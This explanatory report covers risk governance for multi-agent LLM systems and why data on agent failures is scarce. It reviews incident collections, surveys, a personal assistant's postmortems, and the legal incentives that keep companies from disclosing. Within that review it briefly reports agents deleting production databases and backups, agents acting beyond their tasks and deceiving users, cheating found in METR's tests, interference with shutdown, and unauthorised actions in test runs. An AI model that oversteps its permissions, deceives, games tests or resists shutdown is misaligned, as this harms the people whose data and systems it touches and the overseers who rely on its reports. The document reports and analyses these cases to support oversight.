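# Governing risk in multi-agent LLM systems when data on real failures is scarce

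## What is a governed multi-agent system, and why does managing its risk need failure data?

A governed multi-agent system is a group of two or more AI agents that can affect what each other does or knows, where one organisation controls how all of them are configured and deployed. Companies and public bodies have started to build such systems on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to automate work that used to pass between several employees, such as processing an insurance claim or the paperwork for a new hire. To manage the risk of such a system, people have to judge what could go wrong, how often it will happen and how much harm it will do. In established fields, that judgement relies heavily on records of earlier failures. Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, argued in July 2025 that there is little such data for AI agents, and that organisations avoid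 reporting failures publicly because they are concerned about their reputation.

### The agent and its loop

A large language model (LLM) generates text in reply to text, using patterns it acquired by learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. An LLM agent is an LLM combined with software that lets its output trigger actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, describes how the model and software work in a loop. The model plans how to make progress on its task, acts by calling a tool such as a database search or a payment interface, observes the result, and starts again. One layer of software, the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text, and it can hold an action until a person approves it. Another layer, the scaffold,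 supplies the tools and the memory. "Plans" here means that the model outputs text that would count as planning if a person had written it. Reid and colleagues do not claim that anything like human thought lies behind it.

The loop distinguishes an agent from a fixed script that uses a language model. A script that sends each incoming letter to a model and files the answer follows the same steps every time. An agent asked to find a customer's policy might search by policy number, get no match, and then search by name and address, even though nobody programmed that step. This flexibility is the reason to use agents, but it also means that nobody can list in advance every path an agent might take. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, add that an agent may act differently on two runs from the same starting point, that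 a small change in a request's wording can alter its performance, and that it can lose track of earlier instructions during a long task.

### What links between agents change

A link is any channel through which one agent affects another, such as a message, a structured call from one program to another, or a folder that both agents read and write. Once a link exists, each agent's output depends partly on what the others have produced, so the system's behaviour no longer follows from the design of any one agent.

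In an example from the 2026 study, a contractor asks a company chatbot for flights and a hotel for a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot forwards the request in plain text to a booking agent. The text is accurate but leaves out the city of departure. The booking agent assumes the usual case, an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A tester who examined either agent alone might have found little wrong with it.

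The 2025 report argues that agents that are each safe on their own may not be safe together. It names six failure modes that arise or get worse when agents interact, including errors that cascade down a chain of agents and agents that confirm one another's mistakes. Connecting agents can also help, because having them vote on an answer or averaging their answers may correct an error that one agent would have made alone.

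### Three arrangements inside one organisation

In the most orderly arrangement, an orchestrator agent receives the whole task, splits it into parts, assigns them to specialist delegates and assembles their results. The delegates communicate only through the orchestrator. They generally do not see the full task, so if the orchestrator divides it badly, every delegate works from the bad division.

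In a collaborative swarm, agents work towards a shared goal without a central coordinator. Each agent has its own speciality or point of view, and they exchange messages frequently. An organisation might use a swarm to forecast threats, with separate agents for the political, technical and legal angles. The exchange of views makes the swarm useful, but it can also lead the agents to convince each other of the same error.

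In the remaining arrangement, which Reid and colleagues call a distributed autonomous task force, departments deploy their own agents, which then interact. For example, a human-resources agent that processes a new employee needs an IT agent to grant access and a finance agent to set up payroll. Each agent has a standing task and a goal that suits its department but may not suit the organisation as a whole, and it may have to discover the other agents while it works.

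For the 2026 study, Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in the middle of that year. Coding tools were the exception, since they routinely start worker agents under an orchestrator. Customer-facing systems tended to pass a case from one agent to the next, often with only one agent active at a time. The researchers had not yet seen an organisation intentionally connect agents across several business functions, so the departmental arrangement is still mostly a forecast. However, agents in different departments could already interact by chance through a shared document or calendar.

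### An example: the insurer's claims system

An insurer might use three agents to handle 10,000 claims a month. The intake agent reads the customer's form, photographs and invoices and produces a record with the policy number, the date of the loss and the amount claimed. The assessment agent checks whether the policy covers the loss and decides how much the insurer owes. The payment agent sends the money. Each claim that reaches payment passes through two handoffs, so there are up to 20,000 handoffs a month.

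The example is invented, but it is close to what insurers have begun to do. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which the company launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims of up to A$500 for food spoiled in a power cut. Seven agents check the cover, the weather, signs of fraud and other matters, and an employee then decides on payment. The iTnews article *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process* reports that Suncorp, another insurer in Australia, expected to put about five agents into production for parts of its claims process and wanted a person to review every claim that an agent would reject. The invented insurer goes further than Allianz because its payment agent can pay an ordinary claim without anyone's approval.

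The insurer's system is a governed deployment as long as the insurer decides how all three agents work and what each may do. Reid and colleagues still count it as one if the insurer rents the underlying model from a supplier, because insurer and supplier then jointly deploy one agent. If a customer sends their own agent to file the claim, the system is no longer a governed deployment, because it now includes an agent outside the insurer's control. The insurer then needs a different kind of governance.

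### How organisations assess risk

The 2025 report takes its vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, gives guidelines for any kind of risk in any sector. ISO confirmed it in 2023 and now lists it for revision. Risk assessment consists of identification, analysis and evaluation, and is followed by treatment. ISO presents the process as a cycle, so an organisation returns to earlier steps as it learns more.

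ISO asks organisations to base all of this on historical and current information and on expectations about the future. It does not tie past incidents to any particular step, but in practice they can inform every step.

| Step | The insurer's question | What past incidents normally supply |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | What could go wrong with a claim? | Failures that have already happened, here or at other insurers |
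| Analysis | How likely is each failure, and how bad would it be? | Counts for the likelihood, losses for the severity |
| Evaluation | Is this risk acceptable, or does it need treatment? | A point of comparison, such as the error rate of human claims staff |
| Treatment | What should the insurer do about it, and does the measure work? | Evidence of which measures stopped earlier failures |

Besides making technical repairs, the insurer could treat the risk by abandoning the payment agent, requiring a person to approve payments above a set limit, buying insurance against the loss, or knowingly accepting it. An outside insurer would also want to see a loss record before quoting a price.

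AI researchers use "evaluation" to mean testing what a model can do, whereas ISO uses it to mean deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Reid and colleagues' 2025 report mainly covers risk identification and the likelihood side of risk analysis. How severe a failure would be, and whether to accept it, depends on circumstances that only the deploying organisation knows.

They also distinguish a failure mode from a risk. Suppose the intake agent sometimes misreads an invoice and records $1,050 as $10,500, and the next two agents accept the figure. This is a failure mode, a specific way the system can fail. It becomes a risk when the insurer considers it together with its likelihood and the severity of its consequences. If it happens in one claim in 10,000, the insurer overpays by $9,450 about once a month. If it happens in one claim in 500, the insurer overpays twenty times a month and loses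 $189,000. The insurer would probably make different decisions in these two cases, even though the failure mode is the same.

The right rate has to come from observation, either in tests or in use. Scientists understand the inner workings of language models too poorly to derive it from the agents' design, and the 2025 report advises organisations to treat the models as black boxes. Government guidance on ordinary information systems also relies on observation where it can. Under *Assess the likelihood of risks happening*, on the New Zealand government's site Digital.govt.nz, organisations that have figures for how often a risk has occurred should use them to judge how likely it is to occur again. Those without figures must not conclude that the likelihood is low, and should have knowledgeable people rate it on a five-point scale. The scale runs from "almost never", for an event nobody expects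 within five years, to "almost certain", for one people expect within six months or that an attacker could bring about without special skill. The misread invoice involves no attacker, so the insurer's raters would have only the timeframe to go by. To choose one, they would need some experience of this system or a similar one.

ISO acknowledges in general terms that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which matters most when the consequences are severe. It recommends combining techniques in such cases.

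### Incidents, near misses and contained failures

An incident is an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. The insurer has an incident when it pays out the $10,500, and also when an employee refuses a valid claim because an agent summarised it wrongly. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A contained failure is a failure that a person or software noticed and stopped inside the organisation before it affected outsiders.

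These categories overlap. If a payment limit blocks the $10,500, the event is both a contained failure and a near miss. If the wrong figure stays inside the company but corrupts its accounts, and staff spend a week repairing them, the event is both a contained failure and an incident, because the insurer was harmed. A payment that goes to a closed account and bounces back is a near miss but not a contained failure, because only luck prevented the loss.

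A blocked payment is as informative about likelihood as one that went out, since both count towards the rate at which the intake agent misreads invoices. However, a customer may complain or go to a newspaper about an incident, whereas outsiders normally don't learn of a contained failure unless the organisation discloses it. The organisation may well have internal records of such failures. According to Drata, a compliance-software company, the Australian prudential regulator's standard CPS 230 requires the firms under it to record operational risk incidents and near misses. These records help the firm that keeps them, but not another insurer that is about to deploy its first agents.

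### The claim of July 2025

Alistair Reid, Simon O'Callaghan, Liam Carroll and Tiberio Caetano wrote the report, which Gradient Institute published on 29 July 2025. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says in its notice *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025) that it commissioned the report to better understand emerging AI risks to the country. The report is for the people accountable for agents inside organisations: system owners, executives, board members and risk managers.

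In the closing discussion of their report, Reid and colleagues write that little data exists so far on how agent systems fail in actual use, and that this is true of contained failures as well as those that got out. The first reason they give is that the technology is recent and industry is only starting to use agents. They attribute the scarcity of publicly reported failures to "the reputational concerns of organisations", but cite no survey or study. They predict that public reports will likely remain scarce "until a system fails spectacularly and publicly".

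They said no such failure had yet happened in deployment, but they saw compelling reasons to expect one soon. For example, they said miscommunication between customer-facing agents might empty a person's bank account or merge one person's insurance claim with someone else's.

Reid and colleagues then concede that neither their list of failure modes nor their methods are mature, but add that this "does not mean organisations should delay". They do not say what organisations might delay, but the rest of the sentence is about the many ways to understand and manage risk with present knowledge, so they most likely mean managing risk rather than deploying the systems.

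## What does the public record of agent failures contain?

By the autumn of 2026, public collections listed hundreds of AI agent incidents. Most entries exist because a developer, victim, researcher or journalist chose to publish something. Few involve several agents acting together, and failures that were contained hardly appear.

### Where the general collections get their cases

The best-known collections cover AI of every kind, from chatbots to face recognition. Sean McGregor started work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes and AI had no shared record of failures like the one in aviation. Its editors use published accounts to catalogue events that harm individuals or society (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries,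 runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor to give policymakers evidence. The monitor collects news reports largely through software. AIAAIC, an independent repository, also relies on public sources and includes controversies about AI and algorithms as well as harms.

McGregor had expected companies and governments to contribute their own records, but he writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that after eight years this has not happened in the way he hoped. He attributes the companies' reluctance mainly to legal liability.

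A failure therefore enters one of these collections only if somebody notices it, connects it with an AI system and publishes an account, and an editor or a program then recognises the account as a case. If a clerk at the insurer corrects a misread invoice before payment, nobody outside hears of it. On an MIT site that sorts the AI Incident Database's cases by category, only 2% fall before deployment, which is when an organisation would hope to find most of its failures. About half are labelled "intentional", so many of them probably involve fraud or abuse rather than a system going wrong. A language model assigned these labels, so the shares are approximate.

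Even when the press covers a failure well, the public record usually lacks the evidence an engineer would want. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that incident reporting relies largely on public data, which leaves out an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning text it generates before acting) and its browser history.

The size of an incident collection depends on whether one counts incidents or reports about them. Globaia's *Already Happening* lists more than 14,000 entries for the OECD monitor and more than 5,000 for the AI Incident Database. In September 2026, the newest incident on the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was number 1697, and a news report attached to it was number 7977, so the figure of 5,000 most likely counts reports. One incident can have many reports. The database's *AI agent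 systems* page has 34 for a single espionage campaign and 12 for the agent attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026. The database also includes incidents that have no bearing on how agents fail. Incident 1697, for example, is about a police officer in California who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing.

### The deletions that made the news

In July 2025, the month of Gradient Institute's report, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying out the product and posting about it online. Hoodline's *San Diego Upstart Races to Rein in Rogue AI After Meta Meltdown* (2026) mentions viral reports that an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants, emptied a researcher's inbox. In April 2026, PocketOS, which runs software for rental businesses, lost its production database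 and backups. According to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 through the coding tool Cursor misinterpreted a routine task and deleted them. PocketOS was down for 30 hours. The summary in the OECD entry is labeled as AI-generated.

In each of these cases, one agent took one drastic action, and the victim could hardly miss the result. The people who lost their data were also using somebody else's agent, so they probably risked less by telling the story than they would have by admitting a failure in their own product. The insurer's misread invoice has none of these features. The claimant who receives $9,450 too much has no reason to complain, and the error looks like an ordinary payment until somebody checks the invoice.

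Internal failures sometimes become public. Hoodline also refers to a mid-March 2026 incident inside Meta that was rated "Sev 1". But the examples in the press are mostly of coding agents and personal assistants that destroyed something quickly.

### Collections devoted to agents

Several organisations have compiled lists of agent incidents, and most of them sell security products. Manifold Security, a start-up, keeps a ledger of incidents and sells software that tracks which company systems agents access and alerts security staff. Enkrypt AI, which publishes the *Agent Incident Registry*, and Cyera, which publishes *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, also sell AI security tools. These companies benefit if customers think agents are dangerous, but readers can check most of their cases against a public source.

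METR, a non-profit research organisation that tests AI models and has no such product to sell, publishes *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, describes another list, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* is a much larger index. In October 2026, Hackmageddon, a blog that tracks cyber attacks, started a live timeline, *Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

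| Collection | What it takes to be included | Count |
|---|---|---|
| METR | An agent took steps clearly against the user's intention, outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour | 44 |
| Manifold | A public report of an agent taking a harmful action that its operator did not intend | 59, from July 2025 to September 2026 |
| Enkrypt AI | A disclosed event with an agent as actor, target or source of the problem, backed by a source that Enkrypt has retrieved and quoted | Record numbers for 2025 reach at least 61 |
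| Vienna, as reported by ITWeb | An incident involving an autonomous agent, such as a deletion, an intrusion, a financial transaction or interference with a shutdown | 30 since 2022 |
| Cyera | An agent caused damage and no attacker was involved | 188 |
| *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* | A publicly disclosed security incident involving generative AI or agents | Over 7,000 |

Manifold's rule and Cyera's sound almost the same, yet Cyera's count is three times as high.

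METR gives the clearest account of where its cases come from. Of its 44 cases, 18 came from its own tests of models that developers had shared with it. METR chose the most interesting from more than 100 solutions in which it had found cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, which METR searched with an LLM agent. Of these, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes alongside its models, and three were in an OpenAI blog post. METR believes that most of the 24 happened in real use. Companies that took part in METR's assessment of February and March 2026 shared the last two cases anonymously.

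Almost half of METR's list therefore comes from Anthropic's publications. Anthropic's models may misbehave more than others, or Anthropic may publish more about them, and readers can't tell which from the list. Enkrypt AI warns users of its own registry that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked". The two anonymous cases are a small exception, because the companies shared those failures without being named.

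METR also scored the incidents for overreach, meaning how far an agent went beyond its task, and for deception. It found elements of both in 25 of the 44. In none did the agent effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. But incidents in which an agent erased its logs would have been less likely to end up on the list. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never noticed.

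### Why the counts cannot be added together

One obstacle is that the collections overlap. A coding agent that deletes a production database by mistake meets the inclusion rules of Manifold, Cyera, Enkrypt AI and the Vienna database, so a single event could appear four times in a combined total. Enkrypt gives each record a permanent number, modeled on the CVE numbers that security researchers use to refer to the same software flaw. If the other compilers used these numbers too, they could find duplicates easily. For now, somebody would have to compare the descriptions by hand.

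The compilers may also differ over what counts as one incident. ITWeb mentions that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which agents had uploaded users' images to outside platforms. An editor might enter the disclosure as one incident or as 53. A list of 30 incidents that counted it once would grow to 82 if it counted each case separately.

The sources also differ on whether an incident has to cause harm. Enkrypt sorts its records into attacks and misuse observed in the wild, safety failures that no adversary triggered, disclosed vulnerabilities, and demonstrations by researchers. It records separately whether a real party suffered real consequences, so it includes a researcher's demonstration that an agent could leak customer data but does not count it as harm. Manifold counts only harmful actions. METR asks whether the agent went against the user's intention, so its list can include incidents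 that hurt no one. The misread invoice would not qualify, however much it cost, because the agent was trying to do what the insurer wanted.

Many of the most alarming cases come from tests. The law firm Lowenstein reviewed the disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute made in July and August 2026, and noted that none of the events appears to have occurred in ordinary commercial deployment. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, reports that agents in the Institute's tests took unauthorised action against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. However, the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards to see the most the agents could do, so a company can learn little from this rate about the agents it can buy.

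None of the six collections in the table includes the number of agents in use or the number of tasks they completed, and Enkrypt says that it does not provide base rates. Without these counts, a rise from 30 incidents to 60 could mean that agents had become less reliable, that twice as many were in use, or that journalists had become more interested in such incidents.

### Late and incomplete disclosure

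Manifold has also examined how much companies reveal and how soon. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports a median of 70 days between an agent's first harmful action and the company's disclosure. Hal Lonas, the technology chief of the identity-checking company Trulioo, told IT Brew that this "might as well be two years", though he accepted that a company may need time to fix the vulnerability first.

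The real delay is probably longer, because the median covers only incidents that have become public. The ledger is also current only to 30 October 2026, so it could include incidents from late summer only if somebody disclosed them quickly. A drop in the count for the most recent months would therefore not be good evidence that agents had become safer.

The disclosures leave out most of what another deployer would need. Of the 59 incidents in Manifold's tally, only about 14 (24%) were disclosed with a full explanation of the root cause, and only about seven (12%) with the exact model and version. For the other 52, readers can't tell whether the agent that failed runs on the same model as their own. A security control caught 11 of the 59 incidents, and no company published a log of the agent's actions. Several agents coordinated in six of the incidents. Six cases worldwide in fifteen months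 give an organisation about to connect its own agents very little to learn from, and that would be true even with full logs.

### One system with every postmortem published

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) provides a much rarer kind of record, a full postmortem (an account of the causes, the timeline and the repair) for each of 22 incidents. Wei Wu, an independent researcher, documented them between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in his personal assistant, which is built on OpenClaw. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs that collect material, summarise it with language models and send him the results. Every incident had a silent phase, lasting from 13 hours to 60 days, in which something was broken but every automatic check reported no problem.

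In one incident, a malformed character cut a request short and the server returned an error message. A logging function then wrote the error into the channel the next step read from. The next model, instructed to find common themes in the day's notes, received a batch of error messages and produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". There was no such crisis (this was before the real attack in July), but Wu received the analysis in his routine digest. The same could happen at a handoff between the insurer's agents. If the intake agent's record contained an error message in place of the description of the loss, the assessment agent might turn it into a plausible story about the claim.

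In the 60-day failure, the operating system was blocking both the backups and the tools that Wu used to find out why the backups were failing. These tools returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty result as normal.

Wu's system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, but a person reading the output discovered about 70% of the silent failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or had not arrived. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the audit he had beforehand would have fully caught none of them. The checks he added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13.

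Public collections almost never include contained failures like these. Wu logged 22 in eight weeks from one assistant, whereas Manifold found 59 incidents worldwide in fifteen months. The comparison is crude, because Manifold's incidents did harm and most of Wu's were a nuisance to one person. But if other deployments fail anywhere near as often, the public record contains only a tiny fraction of all failures.

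The study has serious limits as evidence about other organisations. Wu designed, owns and uses the system, so its failures could reach hardly any outsiders, and he had no customers to lose by publishing. He thinks he may be an unusually attentive reader of its output, and he does not claim that his frequencies apply elsewhere. He classified the incidents with Claude, Anthropic's model, which also helped to build the system and write the postmortems and the paper. No independent person checked the classification. Wu left out crashes that were immediately obvious, and he could not include failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study, so those that went undetected the longest may be missing.

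### Surveys in which most organisations report incidents

Surveys suggest that agent incidents are common. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed IT and security professionals online in January 2026 and received 418 responses, according to its press release. In the resulting report, *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 65% of respondents reported at least one incident related to AI agents in the past year. Token Security, which sells tools for controlling agents' access to company systems, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

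The 418 respondents answered an online questionnaire, and people who had already had trouble with agents may have been more likely to reply. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. The press release does not include the question or define "incident", so one respondent might have counted a chatbot's wrong answer and another only a data breach.

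The 65% is also hard to interpret because, according to the release, no respondent reported "zero material business impact". Respondents reported data exposure (61%), operational disruption (43%) and financial loss (35%). In Wu's records, by contrast, many failures had little effect beyond the time needed to repair them. If every incident in the survey really had a material impact, then respondents either left out contained failures and near misses or had very few of them, which would be surprising. The wording of the questionnaire may also have led people to name a consequence.

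Other surveys produced quite different numbers. Five days earlier, the Cloud Security Alliance released a survey for Zenity, another security vendor, in which 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent. The narrower phrase "security incident" may account for some of the 18-point difference. ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* reports on a poll of cybersecurity leaders by ServiceNow, which sells software for managing agents.

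Such surveys can show that many security professionals know of agent incidents that never became public. In the Token survey, 65% of the 418 respondents, or about 270 people, reported an incident, which is several times the number of cases on Manifold's ledger. Some of them may work for the same company or define "incident" broadly, but both would have to be very common to account for the difference.

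A survey of this kind can't supply a failure rate, because the share of firms with at least one incident depends heavily on how many agents each firm runs. In ServiceNow's poll, 51% of firms ran between 100 and 999 agents and 38% ran more than that. Suppose every firm had 500 agents, and incidents struck all agents independently and at the same rate. Then an annual rate of about one incident per 240 agents would be enough for 88% of firms to have at least one incident a year. At that rate, an insurer with three agents would expect its first incident after 80 years, which isn't credible for a system that handles 10,000 claims a month.

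## Why do organisations rarely publish agent failures?

Organisations may publish few agent failures because they run few systems in which agents interact, because they don't notice the failures that occur, or because they notice them and keep quiet. Gradient Institute gave two reasons in its July 2025 report, the newness of the technology and concern about reputation. The remedy depends on the reason. If organisations run few such systems, the public record will grow as they deploy more. Unnoticed failures call for better monitoring, and withheld ones call for different incentives for publishing.

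### Few organisations have connected their agents

Organisations publish few failures between agents in large part because they have few multi-agent systems. In industry consultations in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues rarely found agents connected by design. They mostly found two kinds of deployment. In the first, employees use agents for research, scheduling and programming, where a person can review the output or software can test the code. In the second, customers use agents with narrow jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents or answering questions from a handbook. When one of these customer-facing agents hands a case to another, it passes on the whole original request, so the next agent has little to misunderstand.

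Organisations with customer-facing agents face a reputational risk, and some also answer to regulators, so they restrict what the agents may do. Some failures are missing from the record because this cautious design prevented them. Reid and colleagues thought start-ups might be the first to find uses for highly autonomous agents, but most of the agent start-ups they knew of were selling narrow agents.

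The consultations are weak evidence about industry as a whole, because the report thanks ten people for them and organisations that agree to talk to a research institute about AI safety may be more careful than most. The rarity of multi-agent systems also can't explain why organisations publish so little about failures of agents that work alone, since companies already use those for many tasks. And coding tools start worker agents so routinely that miscommunication between an orchestrator and its workers presumably happens every day. A programmer who sees a test fail will have the tool try again, and is unlikely to think of it as an incident.

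### Failures that nobody notices

An organisation can't publish a failure it has not noticed. Wu read his assistant's output attentively, and one of its failures still went undetected for 60 days. The AI security company HiddenLayer (2026) surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and reports that 31% of organisations did not know whether they had suffered an AI security breach in the previous twelve months. Companies employ people to look for breaches but are less likely to employ anyone to look for invoices that an agent misread, so they probably overlook ordinary errors more often.

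Poor records make agent failures harder to detect. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which summarises a roundtable on AI, lists late detection and inadequate documentation of deployed systems among the main problems. If the insurer does not keep the original invoice with the intake agent's record, an auditor who finds an overpayment a year later can't tell whether the agent or the claimant got the figure wrong.

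### Firms that admit to withholding

HiddenLayer's survey also contains the most direct evidence that organisations withhold breach reports. In it, 53% of respondents admitted withholding them because they feared a backlash. In the previous survey, 45% of organisations had chosen not to report an AI-related breach because they were concerned about reputational damage. HiddenLayer (2024) dated the release for that earlier survey March 2024, which must be a mistake, since the release gives breach figures for all of 2024.

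These answers support Gradient Institute's claim that reputational concern keeps failures private, but they don't show how much it matters compared with other motives. Neither release includes the wording of the question. If the question gave fear of a backlash as the reason, respondents could not name another one. The rise from 45% to 53% may also come from a change in wording. "Withheld" might mean that a firm did not tell the public, or did not tell a regulator. Only about one in eight of the reported breaches involved agents. HiddenLayer also sells protection against AI breaches, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

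*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 public privacy and ethics incidents, similarly found that developers and users of AI report too little. However, an organisation can stay silent without deciding to. At the insurer, nobody's job includes publishing an account of a misread invoice, so a clerk just corrects the error.

### Reputation and lawsuits

Share prices give a rough idea of what publicity costs a firm, because they reflect the losses investors expect. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), firms that immediately disclosed a cyber attack lost on average 0.3% of their market value within three days and 0.72% within a month, which is $7.2 million for a firm worth $1 billion. This loss includes the expected cost of repairs and lawsuits as well as lost reputation. ISS-Corporate's *Discerning Cyber Risk* (2026)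 adds that the damage to share value can last.

A published account can also become evidence in court. If the insurer writes that it knew in March that its intake agent misread invoices, a customer whose claim went wrong in April can use the statement to argue negligence. This is consistent with McGregor's view that liability is the main reason companies don't share their records. Listed companies also have to consider their shareholders. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* treats what companies write about AI in annual reports as a clue to their exposure to regulators and shareholder lawsuits. A company doesn't remove its liability by staying silent, but the other side then has to find out what happened.

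### How lawyers shape the investigation

Fear of lawsuits can affect whether an organisation records a failure at all. Under US law, attorney-client privilege protects communications with a lawyer from disclosure in court, and a related rule protects documents a party prepared because it expected a lawsuit. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how these protections affect investigations of cyber attacks, drawing on 69 interviews with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022.

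After a cyberattack, the victim's lawyer often hires the investigators so that their work counts as support for legal advice. Court rulings on the Capital One and Rutter's breaches made lawyers doubt that this would keep a written report secret, and many concluded it was safer not to have one. One lawyer explained that when opponents demand the report, it is much easier to reply "I'm sorry, we don't have one". None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

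Lawyers also edit the reports that are written. One told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want a report to call a server vulnerable. Several lawyers were especially keen to keep recommendations out, because if the investigators recommend nine repairs and the client makes three, the list could later help prove negligence.

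Lawyers' choices about which incidents to document make the written record biased as well as sparse. They were more willing to have a report written when the victim had strong security and was attacked anyway than when it had been careless, so the record contains too few of the cases others could learn most from. Privilege also hinders confidential sharing, because showing a privileged document to an outsider can end the protection. Lawyers therefore routinely refused to give written findings to insurers, regulators or the police.

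Schwarcz and colleagues caution that interviews can't establish how common a practice is. Their study covered cyber attacks under US law and ended before companies began to use LLM agents. An organisation would handle an agent failure the same way if it brought in lawyers. It probably would bring them in after an agent emptied a customer's account, but it would be very unlikely to do so after an agent misread an invoice.

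Routine checks are harder to protect from disclosure in lawsuits. When the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to keep two earlier technology audits out of a lawsuit, a court refused because such audits were a normal part of the insurer's business. Several lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that, when overseeing such work, part of their job was to prevent audits that made the client look bad. An insurer that followed such advice about its agents would have poorer records of its contained failures, even for its own use.

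### Suppliers and attackers

Many organisations buy their agents from a supplier. Reid and colleagues describe ready-made suites and managed platforms that let a company deploy agents without its own technical staff. When such an agent fails, the buyer may know only that a payment was wrong, while the supplier has the information needed to explain why. The contract may forbid the buyer to publish what it learns about the product, and the supplier may stay silent to protect its sales. The contracts are usually confidential too, so it is hard to establish how often such clauses prevent publication.

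Publishing a failure can also help people exploit it. If the intake agent misreads every invoice with a particular layout, a dishonest claimant who reads about the fault will know which layout to use. The organisation therefore has good reason to repair the agent before publishing, or to leave the layout out of the account. It has much less reason to stay silent after the repair, unless other customers of the same supplier still run the faulty version.

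### No general duty and no agreed definition

An organisation with all these motives might still publish if it were required to. The United States imposed no general duty to report AI incidents in the years covered by the research below. It also had no national AI incident database in December 2025, when Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) described a campaign to create one. The Future Society, which leads the campaign, notes that definitions of an AI incident are inconsistent and unclear.

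The missing definition particularly affects listed companies. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) asks the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to specify which AI incidents are important enough to disclose. Its examples include systematic model failures and errors that require a company to compensate many customers. Until someone defines this, the insurer's staff have to decide for themselves whether a run of misread invoices is an incident, and it is easiest for them to decide that it isn't.

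### What listed companies tell their investors

Companies listed in the US file annual reports, quarterly reports and notices of important events with the SEC. A false or incomplete filing can lead to enforcement action, private lawsuits or criminal charges (*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, 2025), so one might expect companies to be more forthcoming in these filings than in press releases.

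Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested how often AI incidents appear in these filings. They started with the 1,389 cases in the AI Incident Database dated between 2019 and 2026, and kept the 307 they could confidently match to a US-listed domestic company. Most of the rest involved private firms, people or groups without a clear name, or organisations that the researchers could not reliably identify. The matched cases covered 21 companies, with Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounting for 238 of the incidents. The researchers then searched each company's filings from the twelve months after each incident.

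| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

When the researchers reviewed the three cases with a legal consequence, they decided that one filing did describe the incident itself, which changed the split to five and two but left the total at seven. Even the general language was often only loosely relevant. It matched both the technology and the type of harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of them in the other 194.

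Most of the seven disclosures concerned incidents with large financial effects or formal legal consequences. Zillow, a property company, reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to help it buy and sell homes. General Motors made three of the disclosures. One included a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its self-driving-car business, and another, about its OnStar Smart Driver product, appeared among the company's legal contingencies. The third appeared only in the annual report's description of the company's business and risks, and General Motors reported no reserve for it. Two incidents at Meta and one at Tesla also appeared as legal matters. None of the 57 generative AI errors in the sample, the category that probably comes closest to a failing LLM agent, led to a specific disclosure.

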